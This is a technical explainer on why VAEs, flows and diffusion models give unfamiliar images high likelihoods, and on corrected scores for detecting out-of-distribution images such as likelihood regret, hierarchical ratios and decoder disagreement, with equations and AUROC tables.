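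Codes can be just as uninformative. Braun and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE on handwritten digits, then encoded digits and images from several other datasets, including pictures of clothing. They scored each code by its log density under the codes of the training data. They considered detection almost impossible because the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped so heavily. Their own model represents inputs and codes in one joint distribution and can compute a code's density exactly. It separated the digits from everything except some of the clothing.

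The experiment is limited. Braun and colleagues call it an initial exploration, and they used one training dataset, showed the overlap in histograms without reporting an AUROC, and were promoting a rival to the VAE. But the overlap is unsurprising, because the ELBO pulls the codes of training images towards the prior and nothing in training stops other images from being encoded in the same region.

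Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato drew 10,000 codes from a very wide Gaussian (standard deviation 100), rather than encoding real images, and decoded them. They used an ensemble of classifiers to rate how novel each decoded image was, and counted the less novel half as in-distribution. Code density and distance from the shell were both clearly worse at separating the two halves than a score based on disagreement between several decoders. However, almost none of these codes would lie near those of the training data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar images whose codes look normal.

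An encoder can give two very different images the same code, just as a classifier can give them the same features. In the two-pixel example, (2, −2) and (0, 0) have the same code, although (0, 0) is the most probable image. A score that depends only on the code therefore cannot distinguish them, but reconstruction error and likelihood can, because they also compare the decoder's output with the image.

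## Why do variational autoencoders find some unfamiliar images more likely than familiar ones?

A VAE trained on photographs can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. This is unexpected, because likelihood falls both when an image breaks the usual pattern and when its latent code is unusual, so it should be the VAE's best detector of unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. All three assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images, including their training images.

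The exact figures come from Glow, a flow model. A flow uses an invertible network f to turn an image into a code of the same size, which makes the density computable without any approximation:

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_z(f(x)) + \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the code under a standard Gaussian. The second, the volume term, accounts for how much the network stretches the space around x. Researchers usually convert the result to bits per dimension:

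$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\ln p(x)}{d \ln 2}$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Lower numbers mean more likely images.

| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 2,289 nats per image. The geometric mean density of SVHN's house numbers is therefore about 10^994 times that of CIFAR-10 images.

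The other two models were a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a VAE. Nalisnick and colleagues published histograms for both, and the house numbers again had the higher likelihoods. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) measures this failure in a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Using its likelihood to detect unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of 0.193 for house numbers and 0.008 for handwritten digits, both far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

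The effect is asymmetric, because a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images. It appeared throughout training, and the gap hardly changed when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five models, so the effect isn't an accident of one training run.

### Simple images and shared features

One explanation is that the images of house numbers are simpler. An image's negative log-likelihood, measured in bits, is roughly the length of the file that an ideal compressor based on the model would produce. Smooth images compress well under almost any model of photographs, because neighbouring pixels are easy to predict from one another. Images of a single colour are the extreme case, and the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave them 0.589 bits per dimension.

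Nalisnick and colleagues worked out part of this mathematically. Suppose the training data p* and the unfamiliar data q have the same mean, and approximate ln p by a quadratic around that mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ln p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl[H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\bigr]$$

where H contains the second derivatives of ln p, and the Σ are the covariances of the two datasets. Near a peak the second derivatives are negative, so data with a smaller spread get a higher average likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN's pixel variances are 20, 11 and 21 per cent lower in the three colour channels. This also explains the asymmetry, because CIFAR-10 images have the larger spread when the model is trained on SVHN. As a check, the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

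The variance of individual pixels probably explains only part of the gap. Under a model that treats pixels as independent Gaussians with CIFAR-10's variances, SVHN's smaller variances give it an advantage of about 267 nats, whereas the gap under Glow is 2,289 nats. The rest presumably comes from relations between pixels, such as smoothness. The mathematical result also applies only to flows whose volume term is the same for every image, although such a flow did show the same failure.

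*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence for a related explanation in VAEs. A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes. It generates an image by drawing the top code from a Gaussian, drawing each lower code from a distribution that depends on the one above, and decoding the lowest code. Havtorn and colleagues trained one such model on clothing and another on digits, gave both the same images, and compared their internal features. Features from the early layers correlated strongly between the two models, while features from later layers correlated much less.

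The clothing model also reconstructed digits surprisingly well. Havtorn and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images often consist of familiar edges and textures, which dominate the likelihood. The lowest code in their clothing model has 1,568 numbers, while the two codes above it have 16 and 8, so whatever the upper codes capture about the type of object contributes little to the total likelihood.

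Simple images get high likelihoods only if their low-level features are also familiar. When Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on clothing, constant images got lower likelihoods than clothing, and the likelihood separated the two with an AUROC of 0.928. Clothing pictures have black backgrounds, and a uniformly grey image doesn't match them.

### High density without high probability

A model can generate plausible photographs of animals and never produce a house number, yet still give house numbers a higher density. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, so a region of high density can be so small that samples almost never land in it.

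Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian show how large this effect can be. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around the centre, known as the typical set. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, ‖x‖² is about 3,072 on the shell and zero at the centre. The log density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than on the shell. Its standard deviation among samples is only 39 nats.

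This shows that a model can produce good samples and still assign misleading likelihoods, but it doesn't show which unfamiliar images will get a high density. The simplest version of the idea also fails for Glow. If house numbers resembled the centre of the Gaussian, their codes would have a higher density than those of CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the codes had a slightly lower density, and that the high likelihood came from the volume term.

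### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the models estimate density incorrectly. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs presumably gives house numbers almost no probability, so a perfect model would give them a very low density.

Training does little to stop a model from assigning higher density to unfamiliar images. Suppose a model moves 1 per cent of its probability from photographs of animals and vehicles to images of house numbers. Its log-likelihood on each training image falls by ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, whereas the average CIFAR-10 test image has a negative log-likelihood of about 7,376 nats under Glow. A person looking at a few dozen samples from the model would probably not notice the change. But if house numbers occupy a small enough volume, that 1 per cent gives them a higher density than the photographs.

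Low-level features shared by familiar and unfamiliar images can help explain why flows, PixelCNNs and VAEs all err in the same direction, which estimation error alone doesn't explain. A model that has learned how edges and smooth patches behave will apply what it has learned to any image made of them, and the training loss does almost nothing to penalize this.

### Density depends on how images are stored

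Even a perfect model might not help. Le Lan and Dinh pointed out that density rankings change when the same data are written in different coordinates. Suppose each pixel has a brightness x between 0 and 1, and a program stores y = x² instead. No information is lost, but the density of each pixel becomes

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{2x}$$

Squaring each pixel value x multiplies its density by 5 at x = 0.1 and by 0.56 at x = 0.9. An image whose 3,072 values are all 0.1 therefore gains about 6,750 nats of log density relative to one whose values are all 0.9, which is nearly three times the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. Image software applies a similar transformation when it converts stored pixel values to light intensity.

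Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show when density is nevertheless the right score. If p_in and p_out are the true densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

If p_out is constant, this gives the same ranking as low p_in. Using the likelihood as a detector therefore amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the chosen representation. A uniform distribution over pixels produces random noise, which the likelihood of the VAE trained by Xiao and colleagues detected perfectly, but images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed.

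This argument doesn't predict which unfamiliar images will rank highly in a given representation. It does suggest scoring images by the ratio p_out/p_in, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Several corrected scores replace a constant p_out with something more realistic.

### Comparing the likelihood with a reference

Ren and colleagues proposed a background likelihood ratio in 2019. They train a second model on randomly perturbed copies of the training images, so that it learns general image statistics but less about the objects. The score is

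$$\ln p(x) - \ln p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. If the likelihood factors into a background part and an object part, and both models treat the background alike, the background part cancels. The method also assumes that the perturbations destroy the right things. Havtorn and colleagues object that choosing them requires some knowledge of how familiar and unfamiliar images differ.

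The ratio detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.930 using a PixelCNN, but only 0.265 using a VAE. Xiao and colleagues attribute the VAE's low score to its short code, which makes it smooth over pixel detail, so the two models in the ratio differ less in the way the method needs.

Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with an ordinary file compressor. If C(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits, their input complexity score is

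$$-\log_2 p(x) - C(x)$$

with high values for unfamiliar images. A simple image has a high likelihood but also a short file, so the two effects offset each other. The hidden assumption is that the compressor captures the part of the likelihood that is irrelevant to familiarity, and no more. That depends on the compressor. With a VAE trained on clothing, the score detected digits with an AUROC of 0.946 using PNG files but only 0.553 using JPEG 2000.

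The table shows the AUROCs of these scores and of likelihood regret, the score Xiao and colleagues proposed. The results are from their tests on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Input complexity (PNG) | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
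| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| Constant colour | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |

Input complexity fails almost completely on noise. Noise doesn't compress, so C(x) is large, and the researchers argue that the VAE's likelihood for noise is not low enough to offset this. But they report an average of 5.98 bits per dimension for noise under this VAE, and no model can average fewer than 8 bits on values drawn uniformly from 256 possibilities. The figure may be in nats, and if the score mixed the two units, a calculation error caused part of this failure.

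### Testing for typicality

A typicality test treats likelihoods that are too high as suspiciously as those that are too low. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed one in 2019. It takes a batch of M inputs and flags the batch if

$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln p(x_m) - \hat H\,\right| > \epsilon$$

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data and ε is a threshold. In the Gaussian example, a point at the centre would be 1,536 nats away from the average, and the test would flag it immediately.

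The test is more sensitive when applied to a batch of inputs. With a standard deviation of 39 nats, a shift of 20 nats can't be detected from a single input. Averaging over 100 inputs reduces the standard deviation of the average to 3.9 nats, which makes the shift easy to see. But this only works if all the inputs in the batch are of the same kind, and users often want to know about a single image.

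The test also assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a different average likelihood from familiar ones. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the average likelihood of faces is often similar to that of familiar images. In a comparison in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the typicality test detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.714 but faces with only 0.469.

### Likelihood regret

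Likelihood regret measures how much better the VAE could explain an image if its encoder were tuned to that image alone. The procedure of Xiao and colleagues is as follows:

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient steps to raise the ELBO for this one image.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and take the increase as the score.

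Writing ELBO(x; q) for the bound with code distribution q, the score is

$$\max_q\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x; q) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x; q_{\text{encoder}})$$

The decoder has to stay fixed because it could otherwise adapt to any image. When the researchers tuned the decoder along with the encoder, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195.

This score contains no likelihood, despite its name. Each ELBO falls short of ln p(x) by the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. The decoder doesn't change, so ln p(x) cancels, leaving

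$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_{\text{encoder}} \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_{\text{best}} \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\bigr)$$

So the score measures the encoder's error.

Using regret to detect unfamiliar images implicitly assumes that the encoder makes larger errors on them, so the method would fail with a perfect encoder. In the two-pixel model of the previous section, where the encoder outputs the exact posterior, the regret is zero for the familiar image and for both unfamiliar ones. Importance sampling with enough codes would also bring the regret to zero, because both estimates would converge to the same ln p(x).

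The score was weakest on scenes and faces, with AUROCs of 0.691 and 0.714. Xiao and colleagues point out that these images have textures similar to those of CIFAR-10, and no other score in their comparison did better. Tuning the encoder took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood.

### The hierarchical VAE ratio

Havtorn and colleagues use the layers of a hierarchical VAE to separate what an image shows from its fine detail. Normally the encoder infers every code from the image. In their alternative bound, ELBO^{>k}, the encoder infers only the codes above layer k. The model draws the k lowest codes from its prior given the codes above them, so it fills in the detail from what it learned in training.

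With a model trained on faces, this kind of reconstruction turned sunglasses into ordinary glasses and then removed them, as more layers relied on the prior. With a model trained on clothing, reconstructions of digits became increasingly similar to clothing. The score is the loss caused by the replacement:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}^{>k}(x)$$

A large value means that the upper codes and the prior predict the image's detail poorly. For the clothing model, replacing the lowest code reduces the likelihood bound by 0.056 bits per dimension on clothing and 0.284 on digits. As in likelihood regret, ln p(x) cancels and only divergences between distributions over codes remain.

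| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 0.268 | 0.986 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.690 | 0.974 |
| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB (toys), inverted | 0.965 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.811 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.939 |

The ratio corrects the worst failures, but it does worse than the plain likelihood in two rows of the table, where the likelihood already worked. A larger model with ten layers of codes, BIVA, raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.811 to 0.891.

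The ratio relies on familiar and unfamiliar images differing in their high-level content. Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably fail if the images differed in low-level statistics instead. Blur, sensor noise and a new scanner all change low-level statistics, so the ratio seems poorly suited to many of the covariate shifts discussed earlier.

The reported results also depend on a favourable choice of k. For each unfamiliar dataset, the researchers reported the k with the highest AUROC. A user who doesn't know what to expect can't choose k this way. With k = 2, the average ratio is correctly higher for house numbers (61.4 bits per dimension) than for CIFAR-10 (50.6), but with k = 1 the ranking is backwards again, with 7.6 for house numbers and 14.1 for CIFAR-10. For practical use, the researchers suggest computing the ratio for every k and flagging an input if any value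 differs significantly from those of familiar images.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, studied how to divide a fixed number of latent dimensions between the layers. They make each layer r times the size of the one below. With a total of b dimensions and N layers, layer i gets

$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

For b = 32, N = 3 and r = 0.75, this gives layers of 14, 10 and 8. Of the four ratios they tried, 0.75 worked best for clothing, 0.5 for digits and 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

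A bad division can make the detector much less accurate. With models trained on clothing, the layout used by Havtorn and colleagues (8, 16 and 8) detected digits with an average AUROC of 0.917, well below the 0.986 originally reported for that layout. A steeply shrinking layout (28, 3 and 1) reached 0.715, and one with a narrow middle layer (13, 6 and 13) reached only 0.569, with a standard deviation of 0.33 between runs.

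Williamson and colleagues prove that a best ratio exists, but finding it requires training a model for each candidate ratio and testing it on unfamiliar data. They also appear to measure their budget in channels. If so, the lowest layer's share is much larger than the ratio implies, because each of its channels is repeated at 196 positions in the image.

### Likelihoods of learned features

A classifier's features may be a better representation than pixels for comparing densities. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data at many noise levels, and solving a differential equation based on its predictions gives a likelihood to any desired accuracy.

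With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood of the features was now usually lower for house numbers than for familiar images, and it detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. The table compares this score with two simpler ones on the same features. The first fits a single Gaussian to them, and the second measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Each cell gives the average AUROC for unfamiliar datasets similar to the training data, then for very different ones.

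| Classifier trained on | Diffusion likelihood | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.709 / 0.772 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

Likelihood can thus detect unfamiliar images reasonably well in a suitable representation. But nearest neighbours did better in every case and needs no density model, and on ImageNet-200 the diffusion likelihood did worse than even a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or too poorly trained for 200 classes. If so, this is another case of estimation error. The approach also needs a classifier trained with labels, and it inherits any feature collapse in that classifier.

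### Diffusion models on pixels

The likelihood problem persists in diffusion models trained directly on images. When Shoushtari and colleagues used the likelihood from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.545, close to guessing. Other scores from such models worked much better.

DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and compares the result with the original. EigenScore, the method that Shoushtari and colleagues propose, measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image x given a noisy version x_t. If D is the denoiser and σ_t² the variance of the noise, the covariance of the possible clean images is

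$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t)$$

where ∇D is the matrix of the denoiser's derivatives. EigenScore adds up the largest eigenvalues of this covariance, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions, over several noise levels. It estimates them by applying the denoiser to slightly shifted inputs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore |
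|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.683 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.869 |

EigenScore is much better at detecting the similar CIFAR-100 images, but DDPM-OOD is better at detecting house numbers. Part of EigenScore's lead comes from tuning the noise levels and other settings on validation data. With the same settings for all dataset pairs, its average falls to 0.834, and its score for detecting faces with a model trained on CIFAR-100 falls from 0.700 to 0.448.

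The theory behind EigenScore shows that a denoiser trained on familiar images does worse on unfamiliar images than one trained on the unfamiliar ones would, but this doesn't imply that it does worse on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. For example, if a single pixel's training values follow a standard Gaussian and the added noise has variance 1, the best denoiser halves the noisy value and has an average squared error of 0.5. If the pixel is always zero in the unfamiliar data, the same denoiser's error there is only 0.25. Simple unfamiliar images can be easier to denoise than familiar ones, just as they can have higher likelihoods.

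VAEs perform fairly well against diffusion models on house numbers (SVHN). Likelihood regret (0.875) and the BIVA ratio (0.891) both score above EigenScore and below DDPM-OOD, although the studies used different models and test procedures. But SVHN against CIFAR-10 made the problem famous, and most of these scores were designed with that pair in mind. On faces, likelihood regret reached 0.714, compared with 0.885 for EigenScore. A VAE may still be a sensible choice where one is already in use or labels are missing, but its plain likelihood should not serve as the detector.

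## What is gained by making a variational autoencoder's weights uncertain too?

A Bayesian VAE replaces the ordinary VAE's single decoder with a posterior over decoder weights, so that it can capture epistemic uncertainty about the decoder. If θ stands for those weights and D for the training data, the likelihood of an image x averages over both codes and decoders:

$$p(x \mid D) = \int\!\!\int p(x \mid z, \theta)\,p(z)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,dz\,d\theta$$

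Some authors use "epistemic uncertainty" more loosely, to mean variation between latent codes. *Bayesian Autoencoder for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of brain scans, estimates it by sampling several latent codes for each scan.

### Sampling decoders and encoders

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato sample decoders with stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), a version of HMC that uses small batches and adds friction. SGHMC needs the gradient of the log-likelihood, but they use the gradient of the ELBO instead. The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood depends on the encoder's error, which biases the sampler towards decoders that suit the encoder, so the samples do not come from the exact posterior. They discard the samples from the first pass over the data, then save one decoder after each pass. The decoders may all lie near one solution because the warm-up is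 so short.

In one version, all the decoders share a single encoder, trained in the usual way. In the other, SGHMC samples the encoder's weights too and pairs each saved encoder with the decoder from the same pass. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato admit that a posterior over the encoder's weights may look odd, since the encoder is only a tool for finding codes and not part of the model of the data. Their practical reason for using one is that a single encoder can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, while several encoders may be wrong in different ways.

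### From averages to disagreement

Averaging the likelihoods of several decoders does little to help detect unfamiliar images, because one decoder that assigns such an image a high likelihood is enough to keep the average high. With M decoders, the logarithm of the average likelihood is never more than ln M below the highest single log-likelihood. For 200 decoders that is 5.3 nats, whereas Glow gave the house numbers in SVHN log-likelihoods about 2,289 nats higher than it gave CIFAR-10 images.

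Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato instead measure how much the decoders differ in the likelihood they give an image. Training pushes every decoder to give familiar images a high likelihood, but constrains the likelihood of unfamiliar images much less. Perfect density models would all give an unfamiliar image a low likelihood, but imperfect ones may overestimate it by different amounts.

Let ℓ_m be the log-likelihood of an image under decoder m, and let w_m be that decoder's share of the total likelihood:

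$$w_m = \frac{e^{\ell_m}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

Four scores combine these numbers:

| Score | Definition | Value for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| WAIC | Mean of ℓ_m minus variance of ℓ_m | Low |
| Disagreement score | 1/Σw_m² | Low |
| Entropy score | −Σw_m ln w_m | Low |
| Standard deviation | Standard deviation of ℓ_m | High |

WAIC is the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion. Choi and colleagues proposed using it for detection in 2018, with separately trained models. The disagreement score comes from Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, and the other two scores come from Glazunov and Zarras. A high disagreement score means that the decoders agree, despite the score's name. It ranges from 1, when one decoder has the entire share, to M, when all shares are equal.

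The table shows the scores for five decoders:

| Log-likelihoods | Log of average likelihood | WAIC | Disagreement score | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 five times | −100.0 | −100.0 | 5.0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| −100, −101, −102, −103, −104 | −101.2 | −104.5 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| −100, −110, −120, −130, −140 | −101.6 | −370 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 15.8 |
| −100 four times, −500 once | −100.2 | −32,180 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 179 |

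The disagreement score can be interpreted using Bayes' rule. If the decoders are equally probable beforehand, w_m is the probability of decoder m after the new image is added to the training data. In the second row, the image would raise the best decoder's probability from 20 to 64 per cent. Statisticians call 1/Σw_m² the effective sample size. A low value means that the image would greatly change the posterior. Some active-learning methods use the same criterion to choose new data.

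The disagreement and entropy scores are at their minimum once the gaps between decoders reach ten nats, and larger gaps don't change them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so two decoders that differ by only 0.01 nats per value differ by 31 nats in total. The standard deviation keeps growing with the gaps, but a single bad decoder can dominate it, as in the last row.

### Results on small images

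Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested both versions on three tasks. In the hardest, they trained on eight of FashionMNIST's ten clothing classes and used the other two as unfamiliar images. They repeated this with five different held-out pairs. The table gives AUROCs. They computed WAIC with five independently trained VAEs.

| Method | Clothing vs digits | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
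| Disagreement, shared encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Disagreement, sampled encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
| Likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Background likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality test | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
| WAIC | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |

The disagreement score does much better than the alternatives when the unfamiliar images look very different, but its AUROC of 0.693 on held-out clothing is too low for most uses. Sampling the encoder helps slightly on the two easier tasks and hurts slightly on the hardest, which fits the idea that encoder errors matter most far from the training data. The comparison with WAIC changes both the score and how the models are obtained, so the difference in results could come from either or both.

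Glazunov and Zarras separated the two by applying every score to the same sampled decoders. They kept a single encoder and used three kinds of posterior for the decoder: Bayes by Backprop, SGHMC and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of the optimiser. They tested four dataset pairs, covering both directions, with 200 sampled decoders. These are the AUROCs with Bayes by Backprop:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average likelihood | WAIC | Disagreement | Entropy | Standard deviation |
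|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 0.404 | 0.595 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.597 | 0.612 | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.587 | 0.645 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.933 |

The choice of score matters, since WAIC does much worse than the standard deviation in three of the four rows although both use the same decoders. Glazunov and Zarras explain that log-likelihoods vary more from image to image than from decoder to decoder, so the mean in WAIC outweighs the variance. Suppose a piece of clothing has a mean log-likelihood of −300 with a standard deviation of 2, and a digit has a mean of −100 with a standard deviation of 10. WAIC is −304 for the clothing and −200 for the digit, so the digit looks more familiar even though the decoders disagree about it five times as much.

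The standard deviation also depends heavily on how one samples the decoders:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Bayes by Backprop | SGHMC | SWAG | SWAG, entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.199 | 0.825 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.713 | 0.765 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.933 | 0.947 | 0.593 | 0.800 |

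An AUROC of 0.199 means that the SWAG decoders usually differed more on clothing than on digits, yet the entropy score detected the digits fairly well with the same decoders. A few very bad decoders could explain this, because such a decoder inflates the standard deviation but hardly affects the entropy, as the row with a single −500 shows. WAIC with SWAG also had an AUROC of exactly 0.199 on this pair, which would be expected if the variance were so large that the mean no longer mattered.

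In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Glazunov (2025) reports that an ordinary VAE took 345 minutes to train, SWAG 371, SGHMC 1,473 and Bayes by Backprop 1,628. Bayes by Backprop took almost five times as long as the ordinary VAE, but still less time than training five separate VAEs. Detection also takes longer, because every test image needs a likelihood estimate from each of the 200 decoders.

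All these tests use images at most 32 pixels wide, and the encoders of Glazunov and Zarras have only two convolutional layers for grey images and four for colour. Neither study tested blur, noise or a change of camera, so the results provide little evidence about covariate shift.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The studies disagree about where the plain likelihood fails. In the work described in the previous section, models trained on CIFAR-10 rated house numbers (SVHN) too highly, while models trained on SVHN ranked the two datasets correctly. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that the likelihood did poorly for a VAE trained on SVHN and decently for one trained on CIFAR-10. In Glazunov and Zarras's tests, the average likelihood was only slightly better than guessing, whichever of the two datasets the model was trained on.

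The decoder's output distribution may be partly responsible. Glazunov and Zarras scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and used a Bernoulli likelihood, which is meant for pixels that are either black or white. For a pixel with value v, the best log-likelihood any decoder can reach is

$$v \ln v + (1-v)\ln(1-v)$$

This is zero for v = 0 or v = 1, but −0.693 for v = 0.5. An image of 3,072 mid-grey values therefore loses at least 2,129 nats even if the decoder reconstructs it perfectly. Images of house numbers have less contrast than CIFAR-10 images, so this likelihood could cancel much of the advantage that house numbers have under other models.

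### Uncertain weights or noisy estimates?

Glazunov's dissertation casts doubt on the role of the weight posterior. Each decoder's likelihood is estimated from randomly drawn codes, so the scores would vary even if all the decoders were identical. To measure this effect, Glazunov used one ordinary VAE to estimate each image's likelihood several times, drawing new codes each time, and applied the same scores to the repeated estimates.

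The ordinary VAE did as well as the Bayesian one. For a model trained on MNIST and tested on clothing, the standard deviation gave an AUROC of 0.998 with either. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ordinary VAE reached 0.931 and the Bayesian VAE 0.909. The match also holds for the other scores. The table compares Glazunov's ordinary VAE with the earlier results for Bayes by Backprop, both trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST:

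| Score | Bayesian VAE | One ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.404 | 0.467 |
| WAIC | 0.595 | 0.641 |
| Disagreement | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| Entropy | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Standard deviation | 0.996 | 0.997 |

The importance-sampling formula shows what the noise measures. For a single code z drawn from the encoder, the estimate is

$$\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)} = p(x)\,\frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

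If the encoder outputs the exact posterior, the last fraction is always 1, and every draw gives the same estimate. The noise in the estimates therefore comes only from encoder error. Like likelihood regret, the noise shrinks as the number of codes per estimate grows, and it is zero for all three images in the two-pixel model.

Glazunov concludes that Bayesian inference over the weights is unnecessary for this purpose. The experiment shows that noise alone is enough for good detection on these datasets, but it doesn't show that the sampled decoders agree with one another. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also used importance sampling, so noise may account for part of their results too. Drawing enough codes to make the noise negligible would show how much of the disagreement comes from the decoders.

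Glazunov examined the parts of the estimate separately and found that most of the variation came from the decoder's term, ln p(x | z). This supports a simpler score called the hole indicator, which is the standard deviation of ln p(x | z) over codes drawn from the encoder. Holes are regions of the code space that few training images occupy and where, according to Glazunov, unfamiliar images tend to land. However, the indicator can miss unfamiliar images. In the two-pixel model, it is 0.69 nats for the familiar image (1, 1) and 1.89 for the overly bright (6, 6), but only 0.63 for (2, −2), an image that breaks the training pattern.

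### Comparing reconstructions instead of likelihoods

*Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) trains several decoders with one encoder, choosing a decoder at random for each batch. The uncertainty at a code is the standard deviation of each pixel across the decoders, averaged over the pixels. Every decoder receives the same code, which removes the sampling noise. The uncertainty generally grew with distance from the training images' codes. But like other scores that depend only on the code, it cannot flag an unfamiliar image if the encoder gives it a code near those of familiar images.

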